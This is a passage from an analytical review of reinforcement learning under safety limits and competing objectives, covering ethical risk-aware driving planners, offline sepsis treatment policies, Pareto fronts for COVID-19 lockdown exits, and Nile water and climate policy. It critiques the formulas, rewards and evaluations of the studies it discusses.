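Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula fitted to American crash records. It depends mainly on how much a collision changes a person's speed. For road user A hit by B, with masses m_A and m_B, this is

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × relative speed

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A planner that protects only the car's passengers can therefore ignore most of the harm it might do.

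The planner combines travel time and comfort with a cost for risk:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk to all road users, J_E is the average difference in risk between them, and J_M grows with the worst harm that could happen, however unlikely. J_R lowers the weight on people who are responsible for the danger, such as those who break traffic rules. (The paper prints J_B again in the last term, evidently by mistake.)

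The table applies the first two terms, with equal weights, to three ways of passing a cyclist. The risks are invented and in units of one in a million.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Wide pass | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| Swerve | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The planner picks the wide pass, although the close one has a lower average risk. But if a parked van rules out the wide pass, the planner chooses the swerve over the close pass, even though the swerve multiplies the passenger's risk by five without reducing the cyclist's. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

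Because J_B is an average, the same risk to each of ten pedestrians counts no more against travel time than that risk to one. J_R, however, is a sum. With four road users, a jaywalker who is half responsible gets a weight of 0.25 from J_B and −0.5 from J_R, for a net weight of −0.25, so danger to the jaywalker would count in a path's favour. Geisslinger and colleagues intended to rule this out, and dividing J_R by the number of road users would do so.

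The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It takes a path above this limit only if no acceptable path exists, and then it ignores time and comfort. The limit applies to each manoeuvre, not to an average over many manoeuvres.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considers only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one, and exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. This comparison uses the same risk estimates that the ethical planner minimises, so the simulated accidents are a more independent check. In those accidents, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical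 and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

The researchers tested the planner in simulation, not on a road. The other vehicles never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

Learned driving policies more often use a simpler limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a shield that makes the vehicle keep a minimum distance at every step, even during training. Such a limit doesn't determine who should bear the risk when the vehicle cannot keep its distance from everyone. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) addresses that question with a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's point of view.

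### Treating sepsis from old records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and they repeatedly decide how much of each to give.

The best-known attempt to learn these decisions was the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from hospital records divided into four-hour steps, and its reward depended only on whether the patient survived. The researchers estimated that its policy was better than the doctors' and found that mortality was lowest among patients who had received the doses it recommended. Omer Gottesman and colleagues soon warned that such estimates can be badly wrong, and Russell Jeter and colleagues questioned the treatments it suggested for individual patients.

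A reward for survival measures what matters most, but it is sparse. A patient's treatment involves about 20 decisions and yields one result, which makes credit assignment hard. Discounting causes little trouble over so few steps, since with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its value.

It is hard to judge a finished treatment policy from past patient records. One method gives more weight to the outcomes of patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Suppose each patient's treatment involves 20 decisions, and the doctor has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing with the policy on each. They will agree on all 20 for about 1 per cent of patients. If the chance is 50 per cent, they will agree on all 20 for about one patient in a million. The estimate may then depend on a handful of patients, and a search through many policies will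 tend to find one that looks good because its few matching patients happened to do well.

The records may also leave out what the doctor saw. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 40 to 30 per cent among severe cases and from 4 to 3 per cent among mild ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones. About 27 per cent of the treated patients die, compared with 7.6 per cent of the untreated. If the records don't show severity, a policy of never giving the drug appears to save lives. In fact, 22 per cent of all patients would die under that policy, compared with 16.5 per cent if everyone received the drug.

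*Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* reports that most treatment studies have used algorithms known to perform poorly when they learn from records alone. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) write in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* that agents can recommend excessive doses or abrupt changes because they do not account for common-sense limits.

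In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) address these problems with two kinds of limit. The first kind comes from medical guidelines and sets minimums of 92 per cent for blood oxygen saturation and 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour for urine output. The second is a guard that restricts how often the policy may enter combinations of patient condition and treatment that are rare in the records. Earlier methods mostly discouraged unfamiliar treatments, but a series of familiar treatments can still lead to a condition for which the model has no data.

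The researchers replaced the reward for survival with a reward at every step, equal to 1 divided by the patient's SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24 (higher is worse). This gives the agent frequent feedback but favors patients who need help less. Improving a patient's score from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, ten times the 0.05 gained by improving one from 20 to 10.

They trained and tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays. The table gives some of the results.

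| Policy | Agreement with doctors' doses | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 6.32% |
| Earlier offline method (CQL) | 79% | 4.86% |
| Medical limits without the guard | 0.004% | Undefined |
| Medical limits with the guard | 55% | 1.38% |

Without the guard, the policy reduced the number of unsafe oxygen and urine readings in the simulation, but its choices almost never matched a doctor's, and it changed vasopressor doses about twelve times as abruptly. It had apparently found treatments that were safe only in the model. With the guard, unsafe oxygen readings fell by about half compared with the doctors' treatment, and unsafe urine readings fell by a fifth. Some unsafe readings remained because the limits apply only to expected cost.

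The mortality figure of 1.38 per cent comes from a simulator, and no patient received the policy's treatments, so it doesn't show that the policy would prevent 78 per cent of deaths. The simulator predicted each patient's next condition from similar patients in the records, and the researchers used the same kind of simulator to train and test the policy. If the records omit how ill a patient looked, so does the simulator. The figure also excludes deaths after the simulated period. A randomised trial would need only about 470 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this large.

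As printed, the theoretical guarantee implies that 13 recorded decisions can be enough to define the familiar region with 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.01. The formula seems to square the sample size instead of the margin. The standard inequality, which squares the margin, would require about 15,000 decisions.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their guard may prevent the discovery of better treatments, and that records from a single hospital system may not represent others. The model also omits antibiotics and ventilator settings, and lets the agent act only every four hours. Sun and Tang, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compare time steps of one, two, four and eight hours, because long steps may hide changes in a patient's condition. Tu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, work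 on sparse rewards and patient stays of different lengths.

### Choosing a way out of lockdown

An epidemic policy has to balance illness against the burden of restrictions, and a government may not want a programmer to decide how much weight each should get. Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, instead offer a Pareto front of policies for the government to choose from. They used a model of the first Belgian wave that had informed the country's policy makers. In the model, the agent decided each week from May to August 2020 what share of normal work, school and leisure contacts to allow. Its objectives were to minimise hospitalisations and lost contacts.

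A single neural network covers the whole Pareto front. The user sets a target, such as a number of hospitalisations and of lost contacts, and the network chooses restrictions to match. Compared with 100 policies that kept restrictions constant, some of the learned policies led to over 20,000 fewer hospitalisations for the same number of lost contacts. Under the strictest policies, each person lost more than a thousand contacts in four months.

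The front changed little when the researchers added chance to the model. Its hypervolume, which measures the range of outcomes that a set of policies matches or beats, was 0.679 without chance and 0.674 with it, against 0.600 for the constant policies. But both versions used the same best estimates of how the disease spreads, so this was a test of luck and not of ignorance about the virus. Even then, policies in the version with chance missed their targets on average by the equivalent of about 3,600 hospitalisations. (The paper lists this figure first, next to the version without chance, but only the reverse order fits its other numbers.)

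Some policies lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out. Hospitalisations were rising again when the simulation ended on 31 August, so the total left out most of the new wave. Someone looking only at the Pareto front would not have seen this. Reymond and colleagues advise experts to examine what a policy does as well as how it scores.

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) trained a similar network on a new simulator, with infections, deaths and economic cost as objectives. They checked the simulator against real infection curves, which earlier studies rarely did. Its error in the total number of infections was 29 per cent for the United Kingdom and 91 per cent for the United States, while two older types of simulator were wrong by factors of more than a hundred.

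When the agent gave priority to the economy, it dropped all interventions, and infections and deaths rose several times over. This follows from how the researchers defined economic cost:

cost = closures + 5 × quarantine × infected/susceptible

This formula assigns no economic cost to illness or death, so no policy can cost less than doing nothing. Vaccination is also free, so vaccinating without closures would have cost the same as doing nothing and led to fewer infections. Doing nothing was therefore not on the Pareto front for the study's own objectives. Chen and Zilka say that they did not calibrate the cost against real economies, and that their assumption of permanent immunity limits the simulator to short periods. They used episodes of 50 days.

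### Sharing a river and a climate

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025), an agent decides each month for 20 years how much water to release from four dams on the Nile. Its four objectives are to reduce irrigation shortages in Egypt, reduce them in Sudan, keep the water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam high enough to generate power, and produce electricity at Ethiopia's new dam.

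Water engineers' specialised method found 327 trade-offs on average. The best of three reinforcement learning algorithms found 41 and reached 68 per cent of the engineers' hypervolume. The type of network that had worked well on the Belgian epidemic reached only 10 per cent. The engineers' method probably used much more simulation, with 20,000 evaluations against about 830 simulated 20-year periods for each learning algorithm, though Osika and colleagues chose these amounts because results had stopped improving. If an algorithm misses a compromise, negotiators may conclude that none exists. These scores compare algorithms and don't measure how much irrigation water Egypt would lose for each extra unit of Ethiopian electricity.

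*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to 12 world regions. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each region chooses how far to cut emissions and how much to invest. All regions share one vector reward, whose components are total economic output and 1 divided by the global temperature rise since pre-industrial times. The researchers train policies with 100 linear weightings, so they can find only compromises on the convex hull. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the result approximates the Pareto front and does not list every efficient policy.

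Dividing by temperature has the same effect as dividing by the SOFA score. Warming from 1 to 2 degrees lowers the reward by 0.5, and warming from 3 to 4 degrees lowers it by only 0.08, although damage is usually expected to grow faster as the world gets hotter. The survey describes the reward as the negative of temperature, which would penalize each degree of warming equally.

Biswas and colleagues want to make climate policy fairer, but they do not include fairness in the reward and measure inequality between regions only after training. Since the agents maximise total output, a trillion-dollar gain in a rich region offsets an equal loss in a poor one. The simulations also start from a single scenario for population and economic growth, in which current trends continue, so a front computed this way does not show how the trade-offs would change in a different future.

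### Who set the limits and the weights

| Field | Fixed limits | Weights | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Maximum risk per manoeuvre | Equal weights on the ethical principles | Researchers, for the demonstration |
| Sepsis | Oxygen, urine output and familiarity | None between reward and limits | Medical guidelines for oxygen and urine, researchers for the rest |
| Epidemics | None on illness | Left open | Policy makers, from the front |
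| Nile and climate | None on any country's losses | Left open | Negotiators, from the front |

Limits work best where a profession has already agreed on them. Doctors broadly accept that oxygen saturation should not fall too low, whatever else a treatment achieves. Traffic law contains similar judgements. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a speed limit implicitly sets an acceptable risk, but they leave the final weights and the maximum risk to a consensus among road users. There is no such agreement on how many hospitalisations justify closing schools, or how much water Ethiopia owes Egypt, which is a good reason to show decision makers a Pareto front.

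Researchers still make important choices when they set the objectives for a Pareto front. The Belgian study counts a missed meeting and a missed visit to a dying parent as equal losses. The Nile objectives cover only three of the ten countries that depend on the river. A minister can choose any policy on a front but can't use it to weigh an objective that the researchers left out. A front also doesn't rule out its own worst policies. A government could first use constraints to exclude policies that overwhelm hospitals or leave a region without enough water, and then choose from a front of the remaining policies.
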